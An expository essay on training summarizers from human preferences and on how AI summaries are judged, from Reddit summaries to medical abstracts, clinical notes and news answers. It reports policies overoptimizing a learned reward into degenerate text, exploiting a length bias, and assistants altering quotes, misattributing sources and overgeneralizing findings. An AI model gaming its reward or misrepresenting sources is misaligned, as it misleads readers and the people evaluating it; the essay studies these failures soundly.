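Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary of it, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues first trained a model to imitate these summaries, using only those of 24 to 48 tokens. They then followed three steps, which they could repeat:

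1. Collect summaries from the current policy, earlier models and the posters, and have labelers compare them in pairs. The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons.
2. Train a reward model to predict the labelers' choices.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning against the reward model's scores.

In the second step, the reward model gives each summary $y$ of a post $x$ a score $r(x, y)$. If the labeler chose summary $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the loss for that comparison is

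$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If one summary scores 0.5 higher than another, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 62%. The loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47, if the labeler does prefer it, and about 0.97 if the labeler prefers the other one. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all the comparisons.

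The labelers split four to three on the two wedding summaries. The score gap that best fits this split is about 0.29 in favor of A, which gives a 57% predicted chance that a labeler prefers A. The gap would be the same if four labelers cared most about coverage and three about accuracy, or if all seven cared about both and found the summaries almost equally good, so an outsider can't tell the labelers' reasons from the score. Most pairs had only one labeler, so the reward model had to use similar pairs to learn how divided people were.

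In the third step, the policy's reward is the score minus a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original imitating model writes it. β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.05 in the main experiments. Suppose the policy has become 1,000 times as likely as the original model to write a certain summary. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the penalty is about 0.35, and the summary needs at least that much extra score to offset it. The penalty keeps the policy from producing text unlike anything the labelers have judged, where the scores are unreliable. It also discourages the policy from writing every summary in the same way.

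The six written criteria appear in neither formula, so they influenced the policy only through the labelers' choices. The researchers imposed the length limit directly, and the policy learned the posters' habits by imitating their summaries. The loss used neither the labelers' confidence ratings nor their written interpretations. The policy also receives its reward only after completing a summary, as a single number that doesn't show which word or omission lowered it.

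### What the training achieved

Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times as large, which had only learned to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences, the figure was about 70%.

Some of this came from length, because the trained policies wrote longer summaries than the posters did. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the labelers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the ratio of the lengths. They used it to estimate that labelers would prefer the larger policy's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time if both were equally long. Reddit users write these summaries casually, which makes them fairly easy to beat, but the improvement over imitation was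 large.

Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The trained policies scored higher than the imitating models on all four, with the largest gap on coverage. The larger trained policy got a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for an imitating model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

The written guide to these ratings was stricter about false statements than about omissions. A summary with any claim that wasn't in the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. A coverage score of 4 meant that at least one important piece of information was missing.

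Without further training, the same policy also wrote good summaries of news articles, but it kept to roughly the length it had learned on Reddit. These summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 314 for the published ones, and labelers rated them slightly lower overall (5.25 against 5.54). The researchers believe that longer summaries would have scored higher. They had chosen the length limit for Reddit posts and gave the policy no instruction to treat news differently.

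### One summary under two sets of criteria

Stiennon and colleagues print an example, chosen because it is short, in which a 20-year-old man asks for tips about a date at the beach the next day. It is his first ever date, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. He says it differs from a standard first date because he met the girl at a festival a few days earlier, where they danced and held hands. They will cycle half an hour to the beach. The weather is too poor for swimming, and he wants to know what to bring and do.

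The larger trained policy's summary includes the first ever date, the cycling, the beach and a request for tips on what to do and bring. It ends, "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" The paper doesn't give the labelers' ratings for this summary. The table compares how the summary does under the labelers' criteria and the American standard.

| Feature of the summary | Labelers' criteria | American standard |
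|---|---|---|
| Asks for tips on what to do and bring | Good: serves the post's purpose | Good: states the purpose |
| Mostly restates the post's title | No fault, since the reader sees only the summary | Fault: writers should avoid repeating the title |
| "A bit nervous", where the post has "really nervous" | Small fault in accuracy | Fault: changes the emphasis |
| Sentences with no subject, such as "Would like some tips" | No fault: matches the post's style | Fault: sentences should be complete |
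| "Thanks!" | Slight fault in conciseness, but fits the style | Fault: adds no information |
| Omits that the two have already met, danced and held hands | Fault, if the labeler thinks it important | Fault, if the abstractor thinks it important |
| Omits that they can't swim | Fault, if the labeler thinks it important | Fault, if the abstractor thinks it important |
| Runs to 28 words | No fault | No fault: the limit for a letter to the editor is 30 |

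Judged by the standard, the summary has more faults, but most are about form and wouldn't bother somebody on Reddit. The serious fault is probably that the summary omits what has already happened between the two people, because advice for a date with a stranger could be quite different. The imitating model's summary does mention "a girl I met a few days ago".

Someone applying either set of criteria could miss that omission. The American standard calls for purpose, methods, results and conclusions, and this post has only a purpose. The labelers' instructions call for the essence and leave the rest to their judgment. The researchers could have written a more specific rule, because more than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships. For example, they could have required each summary to state who the people are and how they know each other, much as the Welding Institute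 required its abstractors to name the type of steel.

### What the reward model picked up

The researchers tested the reward models on altered summaries to see what they had learned. Swapping the roles of the people in a summary so that, for example, a boyfriend's actions became the girlfriend's nearly always lowered the score. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

Other tests exposed habits that weren't in the instructions. People use one forum in the dataset to share embarrassing stories, not to ask for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to human-written summaries of these stories, the smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. According to the instructions, a summary should serve the same purpose as the post, so the question makes it worse. But most posts in the dataset asked for advice, and the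 model had apparently learned that good summaries tend to end with a question.

The larger reward model correctly scored the unaltered summary higher 75% of the time. It did worse on another test, which compared a post's title with the same title written twice. The smaller model scored the single title higher 85% of the time, and the larger one only 58%. So a bigger model didn't reliably meet the written criteria better.

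The clearest evidence of a bias toward length comes from summaries that people edited to improve. When an edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model favored the edited version 89% of the time, the same as the human judges. When an edit made it shorter, the model favored it 62.6% of the time and the humans 76.4% (a table in the appendix gives 66.0% and 76.2%). Both sets of figures cover the same edits, so the gap is the model's error and not a result of the labelers' taste.

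OpenAI reports that the labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and that the policies converged on the longest length allowed. The labelers' preference is hard to call a mistake, because a longer summary within the 48-token limit can usually include more of the post, and conciseness came fifth among their six criteria.

The labelers' preference for longer summaries was also weak. When they compared two summaries of a Reddit post by the same model, they chose the longer one only about 54% to 57% of the time. But a policy trained to raise its score will use even a small advantage whenever it can, so the trained policy almost always wrote long summaries.

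### Training too hard against the score

To find out how far they could push the training, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with penalties of different strengths. With light training, labelers liked the summaries more as the scores rose, but with heavier training they liked them less even though the scores kept rising. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. According to OpenAI, the best summaries scored about as high as the top 1% of human-written ones.

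In one post, a 28-year-old who wants to take up gymnastics asks whether it is too late. The overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends with an obscene demand for change. Nothing in the post is about postponing or logistics. The same policy wrote that a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a fridge, and ended most of its summaries with pleas for help.

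These summaries still convey roughly what each post is about, which may be part of why they scored well. Any labeler would have marked them down for clarity, conciseness and style, but the reward model was trained to compare fairly normal summaries, and its training data contained nothing like these. The penalty prevents this problem by keeping the policy close to familiar text, but it doesn't make the scores more accurate on unfamiliar text.

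Overoptimization also happens with scores that are not learned from preferences. ROUGE, an older measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used the reward models.

### Preference data since 2020

As the summaries improved, people agreed less about them. Two of the 2020 labelers agreed 71% of the time on pairs from the larger imitating model, but only about 60% of the time on pairs from the larger trained policy. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), annotators compared summaries by freelance writers with those of an OpenAI model and liked them equally overall. Their agreement was 0.32 on which summary was more informative and 0.07 on which was better overall, on a scale where 0 is chance and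 1 is perfect agreement. One annotator, who had earlier written heavily paraphrased summaries for the study, preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though the model copied much more from the articles.

Researchers after Stiennon's team didn't settle on one definition of a good summary. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that guidelines for annotators vary widely between papers. For *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024), crowdworkers compared summaries of Reddit posts after reading three sentences of instructions. These defined a good summary in nearly the same words as the 2020 instructions, but left out the ranked list of criteria. Such a definition is easy to copy, but the practice and feedback that taught labelers to apply it are much more expensive to reproduce.

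More recent work has mostly confirmed that people prefer longer answers, though how strongly depends on the task. *DecipherPref* (2023) found that people favored longer summaries of news articles, but the preference was less clear for Reddit posts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits people favored in chatbot answers in general, using three large datasets. Its numbers are positive for traits people favored and negative for traits they disfavored.

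| Trait of the answer | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The effect is sometimes small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined preference data in which the answers people chose averaged 956 characters and those they rejected averaged 940, a difference of less than 2%. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which training on human feedback greatly amplified a slight skew toward length, and the same seems to have happened with the Reddit summaries.

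Reward models also overvalue features other than length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) identifies lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, where a vague answer touches on many aspects of a question without saying anything specific about them. A vague summary could similarly seem to cover a whole document but, like an indicative abstract, report none of its findings.

Removing the bias toward length is hard because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes experiments by Bu and colleagues with two methods of making reward models depend less on length. Both methods reduced that dependence, but they also made the models worse at predicting people's choices overall and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. The paper itself argues that correcting a single bias can push the policy toward exploiting another. *One Bias After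 Another* (2026) tested reward models on math problems whose answers can be long or short and equally correct. An older model rewarded the wordy answers, while some of the newest ones overcorrected and penalized them. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real cases in which people chose against the longer or more heavily formatted answer, so researchers can check whether a correction helps in those cases.

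LLM judges, which often replace human labelers, also tend to favor longer summaries. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four judges compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. After the researchers forced every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one won 57%.

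Some of that drop may be legitimate, since the longer drafts could have contained more information. The judges' sensitivity to order is harder to defend. When they had to pick a winner between two summaries of equal length, swapping their order reversed the verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favored whichever summary was next to the article. Letting them declare a tie and having them reflect on each criterion separately reduced the inconsistency by 44% to 65%. Zarei and colleagues measured only the judges' consistency, so their results don't show whether people would have agreed with the verdicts.

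If choices contain accidents like these, one might instead ask people what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared the two methods using data from 1,396 people who rated how much seven qualities mattered to them and then scored 29,347 chatbot answers. People who valued a quality favored the models that others considered strong on it, but not the individual answers that scored higher on simple measures of that quality in the text. Participants also differed consistently in how much they rewarded length, although a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate each person's weights well.

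The other option is to infer from people's choices what they were rewarding. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that a small number of features that people can understand explain most of the preferences in seven datasets. A list of such features describes what labelers rewarded, including any habits they would disown if they saw them written down. OpenAI similarly warned in 2020 that its summarizer's training method can move a model toward a well-defined goal but can't determine what the goal should be. It added that deciding what makes a good summary is "fairly straightforward", which is hard to reconcile with its own researchers' 73% agreement rate.

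## Research summaries by language models, scored for what they leave out

OpenAI trained the models behind ChatGPT partly on people's preferences, much as it had trained its Reddit summarizer. *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?* (Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) used the CONSORT checklist for trial abstracts to check what the May 2023 versions of two of these models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, left out. Both models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

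### ChatGPT against the original authors

The researchers chose 62 randomized trials published after September 2021, to reduce the chance that the models had been trained on them. About two-thirds came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* and *JAMA*. They gave the model each trial's full article in a new chat and asked for an abstract with the journal's own headings and word limit. The limit was 250 words or less for 26 trials and higher for the other 36. They also confirmed that ChatGPT had information about the checklist and told it to follow the checklist.

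Two assessors, who did not know who wrote each abstract, gave it one point for each of 18 items it reported fully and in agreement with the article. The authors' abstracts averaged 11.89 points, GPT-3.5's 7.89 and GPT-4's 5.18. For some of the items, the table gives the percentage of abstracts that earned the point.

| Item | Authors | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 98 | 100 | 94 |
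| Objective | 69 | 90 | 60 |
| Definition of the primary outcome | 97 | 85 | 56 |
| Blinding | 60 | 53 | 32 |
| Main result in each group | 95 | 45 | 19 |
| Effect size and precision | 94 | 42 | 16 |
| Numbers randomized | 82 | 31 | 18 |
| Numbers analyzed | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Harms | 66 | 15 | 13 |
| Funding | 58 | 31 | 29 |
| Method of randomization | 16 | 2 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 stated a trial's purpose more often than the authors did, and it always gave a conclusion. It mostly fell short in reporting harms and the figures a doctor would need to judge that conclusion.

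The authors' abstracts were a demanding comparison because they came from leading journals with rigorous peer review. Hwang and colleagues cite studies of a broader set of journals, in which abstracts scored between 33% and 54% on average. GPT-3.5's average of 44% is within that range.

An item scored zero whether it was missing or false, but the researchers also counted false items separately. They found only two in GPT-3.5's abstracts, one of them a wrong number of participating centers, so nearly all the points it lost were for missing or incomplete information. GPT-4 averaged 1.13 false items per abstract, or about 70 in total. Almost all of these came from four abstracts that described an unrelated study and had 18 false items each. Without those four, GPT-4's average score would still be only about 5.5.

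The assessors also picked the most readable of the three abstracts for each trial, but completed this part for only 45 of the 62 trials. They chose GPT-3.5's version 28 times, the authors' 14 times and GPT-4's three times, even though they also scored the abstracts against the checklist for missing items.

### Training, length or the prompt

The study can't show that preference training taught the models to write smoothly and drop details, because the researchers didn't compare versions of one model with and without that training. GPT-4's results don't fit the idea well either, since its abstracts were the least complete and also the least often chosen as readable.

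In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared models trained in different ways, and their labelers gave summaries higher ratings for coverage after preference training. The labelers had no checklist, so they may have missed the kind of omission that Hwang's assessors found. Still, their ratings are evidence against the idea that preference training generally makes summaries less complete.

A more mundane possibility is that the models didn't process the whole article. In 2023, ChatGPT could take in only a limited amount of text at once, and 43 of the 62 articles were longer than 4,000 words. That might explain why the models did better on objectives and conclusions, which come near the start and end of an article, than on results. But GPT-3.5 didn't score significantly lower on the longer articles.

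Length limits explain little of the gap. GPT-3.5 scored about one item higher when the journal allowed more than 250 words, a difference that could be due to chance. The authors scored four items higher than GPT-3.5 under the same limits.

The prompt probably mattered more. Hwang and colleagues deliberately used a basic prompt that, by their account, named the checklist without listing its items. Abiola and colleagues put the checklist items into the prompt when they had GPT-4o rewrite 651 published abstracts of surgical trials. The model had to report each item that the source contained, use four fixed headings and add nothing of its own.

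| Version | Average length in words | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 262 | 9.06 |
| Rewrite with a 250-word target | 219 | 16.46 |
| Rewrite with a 300-word target | 258 | 17.12 |

The shorter rewrites were 43 words shorter than the originals and scored 7.4 points higher, so extra length can't explain the gain. The longer rewrites used 39 more words than the shorter ones and scored only 0.66 points higher. The rewrites were also about one school grade easier to read than the originals, according to a formula based on word and sentence length.

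This is the closest to a repeat of the 2024 comparison, but it changed several things at once. GPT-4o is a newer model, and it saw the published abstract as well as the article, so it could keep whatever the abstract already included. Even with the items supplied, the longer rewrites still missed about a third of the points.

The main reason for caution is that GPT-4o also scored its own rewrites. The score it gave for harms rose from 37% of the maximum to 80% in the shorter rewrites. Yet on the five abstracts used to develop the scoring, it gave the point for harms to two that the human experts had given none. Abiola and colleagues also describe the model's input inconsistently. They mostly call it the full text, but for the large-scale run they mention only the original abstract, the introduction and the methods. If so, the model had no results section to supply new information about harms,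 and some of the gain could come from sentences stating that the information was unavailable. The team did not check the figures in the rewrites on a large scale, and warns that a complete abstract can still misreport a trial.

Even a set of headings may help a language model write a better abstract. In *Comparisons of Quality, Correctness, and Similarity Between ChatGPT-Generated and Human-Written Abstracts* (2023), eight experts rated abstracts of 30 laboratory papers from 0 to 10. The originals averaged 8.09, and those by a ChatGPT-based program averaged 4.72. The gap was large for abstracts without headings but minimal for those with four headings. Each generated abstract followed the format of the original paper, so differences between the journals could also explain why the gap varied.

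People who only want better abstracts may not need a model to write the final version. Abiola and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4 improve their own conference abstracts. Judges rated GPT-4's versions below the originals, but gave the highest ratings to versions in which the researchers kept only the changes they wanted.

Newer comparisons often do not measure completeness. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* (July 2026) reports higher median ratings for abstracts by ChatGPT and DeepSeek than for those by human authors, especially for clarity and coherence. Its six criteria also included accuracy and structure, but none measured whether the abstract contained the facts a reader needs. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists readers' overall preference for model summaries as one reason people believe models have largely solved summarization.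 Hwang's assessors also preferred GPT-3.5's abstracts, but found only 15% of them adequate on harms.

### Complete but overstated

A complete abstract can also draw a broader conclusion than the trial supports. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They called a summary's conclusions "generalized" if at least one of them had any of these features:

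- It was generic, applying to a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It was in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action.

The original text was the baseline. If the scientists had already generalized, the model was not at fault for repeating it.

Twenty of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts contained one under each prompt. The "step by step" prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem, and the "accuracy" prompt told it not to introduce any inaccuracies.

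| Model | Simple request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more common in summaries from every model in the table except Claude. In the analysis of all the abstract summaries, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who try not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one, but they haven't tested that explanation. Length might also contribute, because a single generalized sentence counted against a summary, and a prompt that led a model to write more would give it more chances to produce one.

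Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, worked better than asking for accuracy. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

Human experts did better at the same task. *NEJM Journal Watch* publishes specialists' short summaries of medical articles, and for 100 articles these were not significantly more general than the originals. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. The specialists were writing for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have done worse.

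According to the original abstract of a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's conclusion described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It omitted the doses, the placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

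If an abstract gave the doses, the numbers in each group, the results, the harms and the funder, and then ended with LLaMA's sentence, an assessor using the checklist would find every item, including a conclusion. A careful assessor might still reject the sentence for claiming more than the article does, but that requires a judgment about scope. Binggeli's manual for the atomic energy database addressed scope directly by instructing abstractors to state the range in which researchers had tested a result.

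Some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted are much less serious. One original abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would act differently because of that change. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that a generalization can be justified, and they did not assess whether the evidence supported each one. Their counts show how often models broadened a claim, and the models misled readers less often than that.

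Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training could be one cause of overgeneralization, because people may rate confident, widely applicable answers above careful ones. They didn't test this, and the Claude models, which Anthropic also trained on preferences, did not generalize significantly more than the original abstracts. *Generics in science communication* (2026) proposes that models overrate the credibility of generic claims. The models in that study rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic wording for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked it. This makes it less clear that people would have rewarded such wording in training, although people don't always choose what they say they value.

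### Omissions and hallucinations in clinical notes

Hwang's checklist score treats a missing fact and a false one as equally bad. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) counts them separately in notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. Two doctors from a group of fifty compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled any disagreements.

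An omission was a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript whose content was missing from the note. A hallucination was a sentence in the note that the transcript did not support. Either was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and otherwise "minor". The team then graded the risk of the major errors by combining their likelihood with their potential harm. The harm scale ran from a brief, minor injury to one patient to the deaths of several.

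| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Number in 450 notes | 1,712 | 191 |
| Reported rate | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Average per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Major errors | 286 (17%) | 84 (44%) |

There were about nine omissions for every hallucination. The two percentages make omissions look only a little more than twice as common because omissions were divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which was nearly four times the number in the notes, used for hallucinations. Asgari and colleagues correctly emphasize that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

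The 3.45% rate counts everything people say in a consultation in its denominator, and much of that doesn't belong in a note, so the rate also isn't the share of important information that the notes lacked. To measure that share, the doctors would have had to count the relevant sentences.

The team tried 18 setups, most of them on the same 25 consultations, and the prompt made a large difference. One early prompt told the model that its decisions were "life or death" and that it should include all relevant information. The 25 notes written with that prompt had 24 major omissions. A later prompt told the model to record important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, state whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations fell from four to one. In a separate series of prompts for notes with a fixed structure,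 major omissions fell from 61 to none.

Asking the model to list the facts in the transcript before writing the note made its notes worse, with 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations. Fox and colleagues found that a similar step helped LLM judges detect omissions, so a method that helps with checking notes may not help with writing them.

The improvements may be smaller on new consultations, because the team revised its prompts after seeing the errors on these 25. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, the company that built the system. In a small comparison, notes written by the company's clinicians had fewer omissions and slightly more hallucinations than the model's.

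Reports from hospitals also suggest that omissions are the more common problem. Physicians giving feedback on 100 AI-written summaries reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2% (Stanford University, 2026). They were free to ignore the tool, but according to TechTarget they used its text in their final discharge documents in 57% of cases. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found more complaints about missing information than about hallucinations in 147 comments from ten physicians.

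These rates are hard to compare because studies can count errors per sentence or per summary and can define an error differently. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the review's 30 studies analyzed the risk to patients.

NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, wanted a model to draft the "hospital course", an account of what happened to a patient during a stay. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, the staff looked for an agreed definition of a good hospital course and found none. They spent weeks writing their own before they wrote the prompt, and it required a hospital course to be complete, concise, cohesive and free of made-up content. Attending physicians then rated the AI-originated drafts higher on completeness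 and about the same on conciseness and cohesion. But "complete" is no more specific than "essence", the word used in OpenAI's instructions to its labelers.

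## Newsroom editorial standards applied to AI answers

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked four AI assistants (chatbots that can search the web) questions about the news. The broadcasters' journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey were using chatbots for news.

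### What the guides ask of a journalist

The staff at NYU Langone had to write their own definition of a good hospital course, but newsrooms already had written standards for describing events. The graders' criteria resemble those standards. Two public examples are *Standards & Values*, from the Reuters handbook, and *Section 3*, the accuracy chapter of the BBC's Editorial Guidelines. The table separates the parts of their rules that a checker could verify from the parts an editor has to judge.

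| Subject | A checker could verify | An editor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Material from elsewhere names its source, even if that is a rival | Whether an outside source is credible enough to use |
| Quotes | The words match what the speaker said, apart from small cuts | Whether the quote represents what the speaker was saying |
| Fact and opinion | Every opinion has a named source | Whether that source is an authority |
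| Context | A quote comes with its circumstances | Whether each side of a dispute gets adequate space |
| Corrections | A published error gets a correction | Whether the correction is prompt and clear |

The rule on quotes is the strictest. Reuters journalists may delete a redundant word or clause if the meaning stays the same, but they "must never" alter a quote otherwise. However, correcting a grammatical error "may be valid", according to the same passage.

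A rule can be easy to check even when the subject is contentious. Some people who responded to a BBC consultation wanted the broadcaster to always call Hamas terrorists. The BBC's *Changes to the Editorial Guidelines following consultation* explains that the BBC permits the word but requires attribution. A checker needs no opinion about Hamas to see whether a report attributes the word to somebody.

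Reuters also advises against verbs that imply a judgment, such as "refute", which means to disprove, and "fail", as in "failed to comment". A program could search for these words. It would have more trouble detecting hype, such as calling a modest rise in a share price a "surge", because somebody has to decide how large a rise counts as a surge.

Other clauses mostly name a value. The BBC promises "due accuracy", meaning accuracy that is adequate and appropriate for the program, given its subject and what its audience expects. Reuters tells its journalists to reflect all sides of a dispute but not always to give them equal space. The perpetrator of an atrocity may warrant less space than the victims, and an editor has to decide how much less.

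Most of these clauses govern how a journalist presents facts. Reuters has no equivalent of the content elements for abstracts, such as a list of facts that a short account of an earthquake or an election must include. It also has no separate rule for headlines, though the warning against hype would apply to them. Reuters acknowledges that in difficult cases "there are several 'right' answers, and the rules we use run out."

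### Two rounds of grading

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes the first round, which the BBC ran alone in December 2024. Journalists graded 362 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found significant problems in 51%. According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 19% of the answers citing BBC content introduced factual errors. Of the quotes the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article.

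The second round covered the free versions of the same four assistants, in 14 languages and 18 countries. Each broadcaster asked 30 core questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and 271 journalists graded the answers on five criteria. They rated accuracy in two parts, so there were six main questions:

- Is the answer factually accurate?
- Do its direct quotes match the source?
- Do the sources it gives support its claims?
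- Does it make clear what is opinion and what is fact?
- Does it add opinions that a reader would attribute to the broadcaster?
- Does it give a non-expert enough context to understand it?

For each question, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant problems. Most of the figures for individual assistants come from dividing the counts in the report's appendix.

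| Criterion | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45 | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |
| Sources | 31 | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Factual accuracy | 17 | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Context | 14 | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| Quotes (answers that had any) | 12 | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 |
| Opinion and fact | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Added opinion (answers that used the broadcaster's content) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 |

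The EBU and BBC combine problems with factual accuracy and quotes into a single figure of 20%. Including minor problems, 81% of all answers had at least one.

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Its main problem was sources: 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page, which counted as a significant problem. It also often attributed claims to a broadcaster, with phrases such as "according to RTVE", while linking to a different organization or to nothing. Its overall rate of significant problems was more than twice Perplexity's mainly because its answers were harder to verify, not because it got the news wrong more often.

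The context criterion covers omissions. In an example from Belgium's VRT, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. Both of ChatGPT's numbers are correct, but without the 29 a reader would think that climate change affected only about one event in nine.

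Copilot did worst on context, probably because it gave the shortest answers, as Sweden's SVT suggested. But the prompts did not specify a length, so the graders were judging completeness by a standard the assistants had not been given. A reader in a hurry might have preferred Copilot's answers.

The assistants seem to have improved between the two rounds. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The improvement is more impressive because the second round used free versions, while the first used paid versions of at least some assistants. But the BBC had to choose the later questions further in advance, so they probably included fewer developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. The assistants have also changed since June 2025, so the figures are a poor guide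 to current versions.

### One answer, graded by criterion

When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini based much of its answer on a satirical segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts". It presented the segment as news and repeated a lewd joke from it. The graders found several separate faults in the answer.

| Criterion | Fault | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
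| Sources | The link for the Radio France segment leads to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper | To follow the link |
| Quotes | Gemini changed the tense of a quote and added "non, non" | Radio France's transcript |
| Opinion and fact | Gemini presented jokes, and a claim about Musk's motives from Wikipedia, as fact | To know that the program is satirical, and to trace the claim |
| Context | The grader found "zero context, nothing" | To judge what a reader needs |

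If labelers had compared this answer with another one, many would probably have rejected it because of the joke. Their votes would not have shown that the quote was altered or the link was wrong, and a version with both of those faults but no joke might have won. The separate grades are more useful to a developer because each fault may need a different fix. For example, failing to recognize satire is a problem with how the system chooses sources, while miscopying a quote is a problem with how it writes.

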